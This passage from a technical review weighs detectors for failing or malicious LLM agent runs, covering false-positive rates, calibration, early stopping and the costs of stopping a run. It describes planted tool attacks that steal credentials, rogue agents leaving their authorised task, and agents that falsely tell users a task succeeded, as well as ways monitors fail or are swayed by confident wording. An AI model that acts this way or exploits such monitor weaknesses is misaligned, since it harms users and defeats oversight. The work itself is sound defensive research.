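Both of those AUROCs come from *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, a study of attacks on agents by King, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They recorded 4,047 runs of an agent inside isolated containers, keeping its transcript, the descriptions of its tools and its system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel to open files, start processes or send data. In one kind of attack, a tampered tool reads the user's credentials and sends them to an outsider while the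 agent completes the user's task. The system calls record the theft even if the transcript looks normal.

King and colleagues compared ten detectors, including decision trees that read 86 counts from each run and language models that read a written summary. A run counted as malicious if it contained a planted attack and the logs showed that the attack had taken effect. One tree-based detector, XGBoost, had an AUROC of 0.988 when its training data included every type of attack, and 0.850 when it was tested on a family of attacks it had not seen. The lower figure is more relevant because an operator has to expect new attacks, but detectors with that AUROC can have very different recall at low false-positive rates.

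The attacks also differ greatly in how visible they are. The median number of programs started was 7 in both benign and malicious runs, but the 99th percentile was 63 in benign runs and 23,453 in malicious ones. A strict threshold on a count like this would catch only the extreme attacks, although detectors that combine many counts may do better.

This dataset is large enough to measure low false-positive rates. It has 2,293 runs that count as good, so a measured rate of 1% would mean about 23 false alarms, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5% if the runs are independent. However, 1,002 of those runs contained a planted attack that the agent never triggered, and an operator who wants to catch a compromised tool before it does harm would want an alarm on them. When King and colleagues counted both these runs and those with an unconfirmed attack as bad, AUROC on unfamiliar attacks fell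 by 0.08 to 0.18.

### Detectors with too few distinct scores

Some detectors cannot reach a low false-positive rate because they give many runs the same score, and a threshold must include or exclude all tied runs together. Suppose a language model rates runs from 0 to 10 and gives the top score to 60 of 100 bad runs and 8 of 100 good ones. The strictest threshold that still flags any runs catches 60% of the bad ones at an 8% false-positive rate. If the operator allows at most 5%, the detector can never fire, and its recall drops to zero.

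A judge that answers only yes or no is the extreme case, because it has no threshold to tighten. Dubey tested one, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures with a false-positive rate of 5.2%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75 if ties count as half. Under a strict 5% limit on false positives, its usable recall is zero, even though the difference between 5.2% and 5% is well within sampling error (the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 2% to 13%).

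A judge's confidence scores help lower the false-positive rate only if they differ among the runs it flags as suspicious. If those runs are tied, randomly ignoring some of the alarms would also lower the false-positive rate, but it would lower recall in the same proportion.

### A high F1 score with most good runs flagged

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only the sequence of actions in a run. They reduced each message or command to a type, such as search, edit or execute. From many recorded runs, both successful and failed, they built a finite-state machine, which has one state for each type of action and a link for each transition that occurred. Their monitor tracks a live run through this machine, using the number of different states visited and the "cycle rate", which is how much the run keeps returning to earlier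 states.

They tested it on runs by SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and a bad run was one that failed its task. The monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, and it fired on average 32% of the way through a run. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.859 \times 0.955}{0.859 + 0.955} = 0.904.$$

This result looks excellent only because 84.3% of the test runs failed. A program that flags every run has a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914, slightly better than the monitor's. Cho and colleagues report this comparison themselves. They also give the monitor's *lift*, its precision divided by the base rate, as 1.02. An alarm raises the probability that a run will fail from 84.3% to 85.9%, which is too small a change to be of much use to an operator.

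F1 ignores the good runs that a detector correctly leaves alone. The false-positive rate follows from the other figures:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}}.$$

This monitor's result is 84%. The study's 80/20 split implies that the test set was a fifth of the 2,000 SWE-agent runs. If so, it contained about 63 good runs, and the monitor flagged 53 of them.

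Cho and colleagues also tested the cycle rate alone at four thresholds. The last two columns below follow from their published precision and recall.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | Good runs flagged (of about 63) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 95.5% | 85.9% | 53 | 84% |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 45 | 71% |
| Cycle rate above 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 23 | 37% |
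| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 6 | 10% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Cho and colleagues suggest the strictest threshold for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and the 0.750 threshold for alerting a person. The strictest threshold is reasonable for automatic action, although the monitor then misses almost nine in ten failures. The 0.750 threshold is hard to defend for alerts because 71% of the good runs would trigger one, more than twice the rate in Vicentino's advisory tier.

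The 100% precision is uncertain because it rests on only 63 good runs. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.7%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, and with the same recall, only about 13% of alarms would be correct if 7% of an operator's runs were bad.

The monitor's results on other datasets show how much F1 depends on the base rate. On coding runs from SWE-smith, where only 16% of the test runs failed, the monitor flagged every run, which gave it 100% recall, 16% precision and an F1 of 0.276. It behaved nearly the same way on the SWE-agent runs, but its F1 there was 0.904. On simulated airline customer service, its F1 of 0.776 was lower than on SWE-agent, but its lift was 1.27, so its alarms were more informative.

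### Flag rates and false success

An agent that wrongly reports success may never trigger a loop detector. Advani (2026) studied this failure, called *false success*, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows none. The main dataset was 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Advani labelled a failed run a false success if its closing message claimed the task was complete and did not admit failure. There were 616 such runs.

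The detector is a text classifier that scores each run by its words and word pairs, giving more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. A tree-based model learns which ones distinguish false successes from real ones. Advani ranked runs by score and flagged a fixed share for human review. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were correct.

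A 10% flag rate is not a 10% false-positive rate, since the flagged runs include bad ones. False successes made up about 7% of the runs that the detector compared, so the conversion is

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times (1-\text{precision})}{1-\text{base rate}} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.93} \approx 5.4\%.$$

The same calculation for the other flag rates gives three operating points:

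| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 14.8% |

The detector catches half of the bad runs at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which is unusually good. Advani still calls it "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor" because so many of its alarms are false, which is the base-rate problem Axelsson described.

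These operating points may also be optimistic for new tasks. Joining them with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91, close to the 0.940 that Advani reports for a random split, in which the same tasks can appear in both training and test data. The AUROC was 0.825 when the test contained only unfamiliar tasks. The rates also leave out the 1,114 failures that were not clear false successes, so they don't measure how often the detector would flag an agent that admits it could not help.

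The detector caught 72% of false successes at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, while the best language-model judge caught 13% at a rate of about 8%. Advani compares the two at the same flag rate and reports that the detector catches four to eight times as many false successes. That comparison is less direct because the published precision and recall imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, against 7% of the detector's. Flagging 10% of the judge's test runs could therefore catch at most 22% of the false successes, even with no mistakes.

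Judges did badly because they tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done. Giving them the full task specification did not help. Confident wording can also sway the detector. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in the style of confident completions, both the detector and the judges changed their verdict in about 20–25% of cases.

### Thresholds that fail on another model

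An operating point holds only while healthy runs resemble the ones used to set it. Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs by Qwen2.5 and used it on Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and plan for causing faults. Its AUROC fell to 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised an alarm on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on Llama's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

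The recovery shows that Llama's failures were not unusually hard to detect. The monitor had been measuring how far a run departed from Qwen's normal behaviour, and most healthy Llama runs departed from it too. If a company switches its agent to a new model, a monitor that worked before could therefore start flagging most healthy runs. Sampling settings can also cause false alarms. At a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, 36% of healthy runs set off the alarm, even though Dubey had calibrated the monitor on runs at the same temperature.

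Detectors that read other signals also lose accuracy when conditions change:

- Advani's detector, trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones or the reverse, had an AUROC of at most about 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, a simple version reached 0.79 to 0.83.
- One of King and colleagues' detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.662 on a different agent program. It had relied on a count of temporary files, which the original program created in every run and the new one in fewer than half.
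- Loops were more common in failed runs by coding agents, but Cho and colleagues found the opposite on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. Successful runs there averaged 9.9 loops and failed ones 6.4, so a rule that stops agents for looping would tend to stop the better runs.

Recalibrating a detector takes many healthy runs when false alarms must be rare. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ healthy runs, a new healthy run from the same conditions exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$, because the new run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $n+1$ scores. With five runs, the false-positive rate averages 17%. An average rate of 5% requires at least 19 healthy runs, and 1% requires at least 99. Verifying that the rate holds requires far more.

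A monitor can also keep adjusting after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested such a monitor on simulated robots. The adaptive monitor's false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% across test suites, while the rate for a monitor with fixed limits ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. But when several conditions changed together and failures became frequent, the adaptive monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The robots' sensors and tasks differ from those of language-model agents, so the exact rates may not carry over.

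### Checks that need no threshold

For some failures, an exact check works better than a score. Dubey wrote one check that uses the agent's tool results to recalculate any total it reports, and another that confirms the agent made every call the task required. On the same runs, the check on totals caught 60% of failures with no false alarms among 63 good runs, while the echo-state monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms (17%). Adding the check for missing calls raised recall to 96%.

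Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so a later set of 120 runs on new tasks is a fairer test. In that set, the check on totals caught 54% of failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 good runs. With so few good runs, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.6%. A third check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. The evidence that it rarely raises false alarms is stronger, because it flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the upper end of the interval for its false-positive rate at 0.2%. It caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information.

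Such checks work only when a program can compute the expected total from the tool results and the required calls are known in advance. If a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, the agent's answer can be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

Because the checks raised no false alarms, Dubey could act on them without disturbing correct runs. In a repair experiment, the system returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This recovered 45% of 55 failed runs. Retrying from the same point without the message recovered 16%, so the message helped (p = 0.0005). Across all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became wrong. A monitor with 17% false alarms would have sent some correct runs back for repair, which could have spoiled them.

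The message worked without containing the right answer. Adding the values that the check had found gave a recovery rate of 36%, no better than naming the failed check alone. Repair was much less useful when a tool was at fault, because the agent fetched the same broken result again.

### Why the results do not form a ranking

The following table compares the main results on the same two measures. Each row uses a different definition of a bad run, and how much of the run the detector could read also varies.

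| Detector and test | What counts as a bad run | Share of bad runs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's monitor, AFTraj-2K | Failure in other researchers' agent systems | 41% | 4.8% | 5% budget |
| Dubey's check on totals, new tasks | Wrong final result | 47% | 54% | 0 of 64 |
| Cho and colleagues, strictest threshold | Coding task not solved | 84% | 11.3% | 0 of about 63 |
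| Cho and colleagues, next threshold | Coding task not solved | 84% | 38.9% | about 10% |
| Advani's detector, 5% flagged | False claim of completion | 7% | 51% | about 1.5% |
| Advani's detector, 10% flagged | False claim of completion | 7% | 72% | about 5.4% |

Advani's detector has the highest recall in the table, but it had the advantage of processing finished conversations. Most of its signal was present without the closing message, though it still had the rest of the completed conversation. The cycle-rate monitor had to flag failures during the run, and at its strictest threshold it fired on average 59% of the way through. Its task was also broader than that of Advani's detector, which was built to detect one kind of failure and trained on labelled examples of it. Many failing coding runs never look stuck.

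Differences in the good runs matter just as much. A detector will raise few false alarms on easy tasks that agents complete in a few routine steps, but it may flag many good runs on hard tasks, where even competent agents backtrack and repeat commands. Converting precision or F1 into a false-positive rate corrects for the number of bad runs, but not for the difficulty of the tasks.

Dubey's comparison of the checks with the monitor avoids these problems because it uses the same runs and labels for both. To choose between the other detectors, an operator would have to test them all on the same set of its own runs, with one definition of failure, and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate.

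## How does deciding early change the trade-off?

A detector that waits until a run has ended makes one decision and can use the whole record. To save money or prevent harm, a detector has to decide while the run is still going, when it has less evidence. Every extra check also gives it another chance to stop a good run.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a detector fires on any given step of a good run with probability $a$, independently of the other steps. Over $T$ steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is

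$$1 - (1 - a)^T.$$

A false-positive rate of 1% per step produces a false alarm in about 10% of good runs that last 10 steps, 39% of those that last 50, and 63% of those that last 100. A fixed rate per step therefore harms long runs most, and these tend to be on difficult tasks. To limit false alarms to 5% of good 50-step runs, an operator would need a rate of about 0.1% per step.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent. An agent waiting for a slow job may look stuck for ten steps in a row, so several false alarms fall on one run instead of spreading over many. With 50 steps per run and a 1% false-alarm rate per step, the rate per run would be 4.9% if scores moved together in blocks of ten steps, because the run would amount to five separate checks. It would be 1% if all 50 steps always agreed, and 50% if no good run ever set off more than one false alarm. Knowing only the rate per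 step therefore narrows the rate per run to between 1% and 50%.

The upper limit, known as the union bound, holds for any correlation and also applies when several detectors run side by side. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks five signals in a language model and tests each for both rises and falls. To use the bound, the method allots each of the ten tests a tenth of the permitted false-alarm rate, but the tests exceeded their shares on new healthy data. In a synthetic check with 12 independent signals and only two healthy series for setting thresholds, 98.5% of new healthy series set off at least one alarm.

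### Adding up weak evidence

A detector that evaluates each step separately can also miss a run that deteriorates slowly. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarms in Dubey's monitors can catch such a run because they add up small excesses across steps.

Suppose the error score of a healthy step averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. A rule that fires on any single score above 3 would stop 6.5% of healthy 50-step runs and take 44 steps on average to detect the fault. A cumulative sum that subtracts $\kappa = 0.5$ at every step and has a threshold of 5 would stop about 5% of the healthy runs and detect the fault in about 10 steps. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. Correlation between steps would raise the cumulative sum's false-alarm rate.

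A higher threshold delays detection. After the fault, the sum in this example rises by 0.5 per step on average, so each extra point of threshold adds about two steps of delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies a cumulative sum to groups of agents, also concludes that the delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold.

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor that kept a running total of modelled "frustration" for coding agents. Unlike a cumulative sum, this score could not fall again during ordinary work, and it rose to its maximum in all five runs. Alarms based on the monitor's state fired on 39% to 83% of steps. Modgil first attributed the lack of recovery to the agents, then published a correction explaining that the decay meant to lower the score had never run and that none of the monitor's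 rules could register a recovery.

Adding up scores works better for catching an agent that wanders than one that does its damage in a single step, such as by deleting the backups. A single score of 4 would trigger the simple rule above, but would raise the cumulative sum from 0 to only 3.5.

Improving the score may reduce delay more than accumulating it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested alarms for when a language model begins to invent facts in a text. Replacing a linear score with a nonlinear one cut the average delay by 12.9 tokens. Switching from a threshold on each score to a cumulative sum then cut it by another 4.5 tokens (95% interval 1.8 to 7.1).

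Papers on cumulative sums often report the average distance between false alarms instead of a false-positive rate. If false alarms come at a steady rate of one per 1,000 healthy steps, about 5% of 50-step runs will contain one.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Dubey and *PrefixGuard* set their thresholds from the highest score in each calibration run. That score already reflects the run's length and the correlation between its steps. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to cumulative-sum alarms and four other kinds in long dialogues.

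The CRC Monitor is a simple example. It comes from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, and CRC stands for conformal risk control. A second model, called a verifier, scores the output after every step, and the monitor fires the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator collects $n$ complete good outputs and counts the number $k$ that would have set off an alarm at any point. The monitor uses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

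$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted false-positive rate. With 99 good outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most four of them.

This rule keeps the false-positive rate within the limit only on average over possible calibration sets. With sets of 99 outputs, the true rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of them. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that keeps the true rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow one flagged output out of 99 instead of four. An operator who stops runs automatically has good reason to prefer the stricter version, because they will use a single calibrated threshold.

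The same method can limit missed detections instead. The operator then calibrates on bad outputs and accepts whatever false-positive rate results. This approach suits alerts to a person better than automatic termination.

### Using the history of scores

The CRC Monitor ignores everything before the latest score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole sequence. After step $t$, their method compares how likely the scores $S_1, \ldots, S_t$ would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

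$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}.$$

Nobody knows these two probabilities, so e-valuator trains a classifier for each step to estimate the run's chance of success and calculates the ratio from that estimate. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after four steps the classifier estimates a 10% chance of success. The odds of failure were 2 to 3 before the run started and are now 9 to 1. Dividing the new odds by the old gives $M_4 = 13.5$, so the scores are 13.5 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

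If the ratio were exact, firing when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$ would limit the false-positive rate to $\alpha$ for runs of any length. In a successful run, $M_t$ behaves like the money of a gambler who plays fair games and cannot go into debt. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. With a 5% limit, the threshold would be 20, and the run in the example would continue.

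Estimated ratios can break this guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues use an exact binomial calculation to set the threshold from the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful calibration run. If there are too few successful runs to support the limit, the method never fires.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones, with a permitted false-positive rate of 40%. A threshold on the latest score, calibrated in the same way, caught 36% and stopped 12%. An uncalibrated threshold on that score caught 84% but stopped 60%. Switching at random between the two simpler rules would catch about 55% of failing runs at a false-positive rate of 31%, so using the history of scores added about 23 points of recall on this test.

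The token savings were less impressive. On MATH, a set of competition problems, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would use about as many tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. By the time the evidence against a run is strong, the agent has often used most of its tokens, so stopping it then saves little.

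Schirmer and colleagues compared the CRC Monitor with e-valuator using the same verifier scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results at a 20% limit on false alarms:

| Test | Recall, CRC Monitor | Recall, e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
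| Maths answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm, harmful outputs | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, harmful conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The CRC Monitor's earlier alarms do not prove that it detects the same failure sooner. Each monitor's average alarm time covers only the bad outputs it caught, and the CRC Monitor caught far fewer on the red-teaming conversations. If it missed the cases that became clear late, that alone would make its average earlier.

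Verifier quality mattered more than the choice between the two methods. On FineHarm, the verifier was trained to spot harm token by token, and both monitors caught nearly everything. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, recall at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. None of their tests involved agents that use tools, and a limit of 20% or 30% is far too loose for stopping useful work automatically.

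### Stopping runs in the first rounds

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop failing runs within the first six rounds of action and response. They use "recall" for the share of *successful* runs that the monitor leaves alone, so a "90% recall target" permits a false-positive rate of 10% and does not specify how many failing runs the monitor catches. The figures below use this report's terms.

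The detector is a cascade of up to six checks, called gates, one after each of the first six rounds. At each gate, a linear probe estimates the chance of failure from the model's internal activations at the end of its latest action. The run stops if the estimate exceeds that gate's threshold.

Controlling each gate separately does not control the whole cascade. If two gates each stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop 2% when both make the same mistakes and 4% when they make different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds in several steps:

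1. They give each gate a budget, the share of successful runs that it must let through. The choices are 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, and a gate set to 100% never fires.
2. They set the gate's threshold from successful calibration runs, using a Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the lowest true survival rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass a gate, the 95% lower bound is only 93.8%, so the gate meets a budget of 90% but not one of 95%.
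3. They try all 46,656 combinations of budgets on a separate set of tasks. Among those that keep enough successful runs, with a margin of two percentage points, they choose the one that saves the most tokens.
4. If an operator needs a formal guarantee, they freeze the chosen cascade and test it once on new runs.

The margin is there because the best of 46,656 combinations will owe its result partly to luck. In one setting, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the data with a permitted false-positive rate of 5%. On test data, 10 of the 20 cascades exceeded the limit without the margin, and one did with it. At a 10% limit, four of the 20 exceeded it despite the margin.

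They tested the cascade with three small open models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the average share of generated tokens saved.

| Task and model | Cascade, 10% false positives allowed | Cascade, 5% allowed | Cascade, 3% allowed | Best single gate, 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 40.1% |
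| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 22.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 2.8% |

Refusing 10% of runs at random would save about 10% of tokens, and the cascade saves much more than that even in its weakest setting. Several gates do better than one because failure becomes predictable at different times. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third. A single gate has to be placed either before the signal is reliable or later, when the early savings are lost.

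Some of the early signal may reflect how difficult the task is rather than how the run is going. After one round, the agent has had little time to make a mistake, yet the probe's AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft was already 0.86. Ruan and colleagues tested probes only on tasks they had not seen in training, but a probe can still learn what difficult tasks have in common. This may not matter for saving tokens, but it matters a great deal to an operator whose difficult tasks are the valuable ones, since a cascade that stops 10% of successful runs overall could stop a much larger share of the successes on hard tasks.

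A formal guarantee needs a lot of data. To certify with 95% confidence that a cascade stops no more than 2% of successful runs, an operator needs at least 149 new successful runs, or 299 for a 1% limit. These minimums hold only if the cascade stops none of those runs, and they do not depend on how good the probe is. When data are scarce, the cascade stops runs less readily. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, and the cascade saved between 2% and 4% of tokens.

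### Can internal activations give an earlier warning?

Ruan and colleagues also built a version that uses only outward signs, such as output length, the model's token probabilities and error messages from the environment. At a 5% limit on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, it saved 9.9% of tokens, while the probe saved 41.6%. Adding the outward signs to the probe did not save any more tokens.

*No Better Than Behavioral*, the follow-up to Vicentino's study of wandering, found no such advantage. It was pre-registered, meaning that its author fixed the tests before seeing the results. It tested on the same 99 runs whether activations reveal wandering before the agent's behaviour does. Early in wandering runs, the model's internal state changed less from turn to turn. A detector based on this slowing had an AUROC of 0.695, close to the 0.688 for tool-use entropy over the first ten turns and far below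 the 0.888 for the late measurement.

At a false-positive rate of 5% or less, the early activation signal caught between one and three of the 20 wandering runs, little better than the one that a random alarm would catch at 5%. Vicentino's late entropy detector caught 11 at 5%, enough to be usable on these runs.

The null result does not settle whether activations help. The estimated difference in AUROC between activations and early entropy was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.170 to 0.211, so either signal could be much better than the other. The two studies also compared different things. Ruan and colleagues trained probes on hundreds of runs to predict any failure in short tasks, and the outward signs they compared with the probes did not include tool-use entropy. The follow-up tested one summary of how fast activations change, on one kind of failure in long coding runs. A team with access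 to activations would have to compare both kinds of signal on its own agent.

### Alarms that come in time

An alarm on a harmful run is useful only if it comes before most of the damage. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measure this on coding runs in which the agent departs from its authorised task, for example by copying credentials to an outside server. They call these runs rogue, and each has a label marking the first rogue step.

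Their *early intervention rate* is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the rogue step or at most three steps later. An alarm before the rogue step earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The rate excludes missed runs, so a detector that catches only one rogue run in a hundred can still score 100%. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which is in the last column below.

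| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Rogue runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| Pattern guard (847 text patterns) | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Pattern guard, with the judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The test set had 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. The pattern guard's recall was only slightly lower than the judge's, but the guard also flagged most of the clean runs. In rogue runs it fired five steps too early on average, usually on harmless code that matched a pattern. Its timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would give an early intervention rate of 24%.

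Felicia and colleagues estimate that if 8.1% of runs are rogue, the judge's precision would be 60% and the pattern guard's 8.9%. The judge's estimate is based on six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 2% to 12%, so its precision could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If one run in a thousand were rogue, the same judge's precision would be less than 2%.

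The appendix gives a stronger reason for caution. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge's false-positive rate was 36.4% and its recall about 62%, while the pattern guard's false-positive rate was only 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because they had not used its incident templates to develop the patterns. That explains why the pattern guard looked better on the larger set, but it less obviously explains why the judge looked so much worse. The judge's precision at the 8.1% base rate would be about 13% with the larger set's figures.

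All the runs were also written by language models and had at most 20 steps. If the judge's false alarms were independent from step to step, a false-positive rate of 5.6% over 12 steps would grow to about 21% over 50.

A three-step grace period can be too long. If an agent drops a database at step 8 and the alarm comes at step 10, the measure still counts the alarm as early. The judge read each proposed action before the agent carried it out, and its median delay was zero steps, so it could often have blocked the rogue action. An operator who cares about irreversible actions should count only alarms that come before the action runs.

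### Disagreement about the right moment

StepShield's labels mark a planted violation, and reviewers agreed well on where it began (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers had co-written the paper, which may have raised their agreement. Deciding when someone should step in is much harder when an agent is merely struggling.

Modgil asked three annotators to mark where an agent needed an intervention in one coding run of 56 actions. They worked independently with the same written instructions. One marked 8 actions, another 6 and the third 15, but all three never marked the same action. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.047, barely above chance.

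All three annotators never chose the same action, but this is weak evidence of disagreement because, with so few marks, chance would produce a three-way match in only about one in four such exercises. Comparing pairs is more informative. Two annotators shared three actions, when about one would be expected by chance, so they agreed to some extent. The third shared no actions with one of them and three with the other, when about two would be expected by chance. One run and three annotators are too few to show how much annotators disagree in general.

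The agent in this run eventually fixed the bug, so judging by outcome would make an automatic stop at any of the marked actions a false positive, even if two annotators had agreed that the agent needed help there. A detector that scores well on timing against one person's labels may have learned only that person's labelling habits. Timing is easier to score against a recorded event, such as the first unauthorised command or the step at which the budget ran out.

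## What is lost when a run is stopped, and what can be done instead?

Stopping a run has drawbacks even when the alarm is correct. The operator loses the agent's work so far, may have to clean up half-finished changes, and pays again for any second attempt. If the run would have succeeded, the operator loses the result too. Some failing runs need only a message or another try to succeed, and stopping them prevents that.

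### Half-finished changes and calls in flight

Stopping does the least harm when the agent works on its own copy of some files, as many coding agents do. Even then, aborts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* often cut the agent off just before an edit or in the middle of a repair. The system therefore completes the agent's intended series of edits before saving them as a patch. The patch is off by default because it comes from a run that looked likely to fail, but the agent can inspect, apply or remove it on the next attempt.

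Cleaning up is harder once the agent has changed something outside its own workspace. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but fails to book a car. If the run ends there, the customer has two bookings for a trip that may not happen. The usual remedy is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling the hotel. Compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any rollback mechanism.

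Stopping the model also does not recall requests the agent has already sent. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an aborted run's buffered output and outstanding work can still reach the application, and how the run that replaces it may have to rebuild state that was still valid. Their system withdraws the old run's permission to publish output or change state, limits how long its remaining work can continue, and marks the completed work that the new run can reuse.

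A restarted run may also repeat an action that the old one had completed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites demonstrations in which returning an agent to a checkpoint led to a double payment. To prevent this, the system can keep a log of irreversible actions and check it before a restored run continues. *Cordon* (2026) instead delays irreversible actions until it can check the task as a whole, which leaves less to undo after a stop. This works only if the agent can continue without the results of the delayed actions.

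### How much a restart recovers

A restart makes up for a false positive only if the second attempt also succeeds, and it rescues a failing run only if the model can solve the task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) argues that current detectors mostly flag runs that a retry cannot fix. The study used coding runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. On the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps, predictors based on the agent's text had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on the share of other models that had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Adding a predictor's score to issue difficulty and the model's identity did not measurably improve the prediction.

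Nearly half of the failures (448 of 994) were on issues that none of the seven models solved. But failures due to chance are also common. In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between attempts by the same model at the same issue. Retrying can therefore fix many failures, but these detectors cannot identify which ones.

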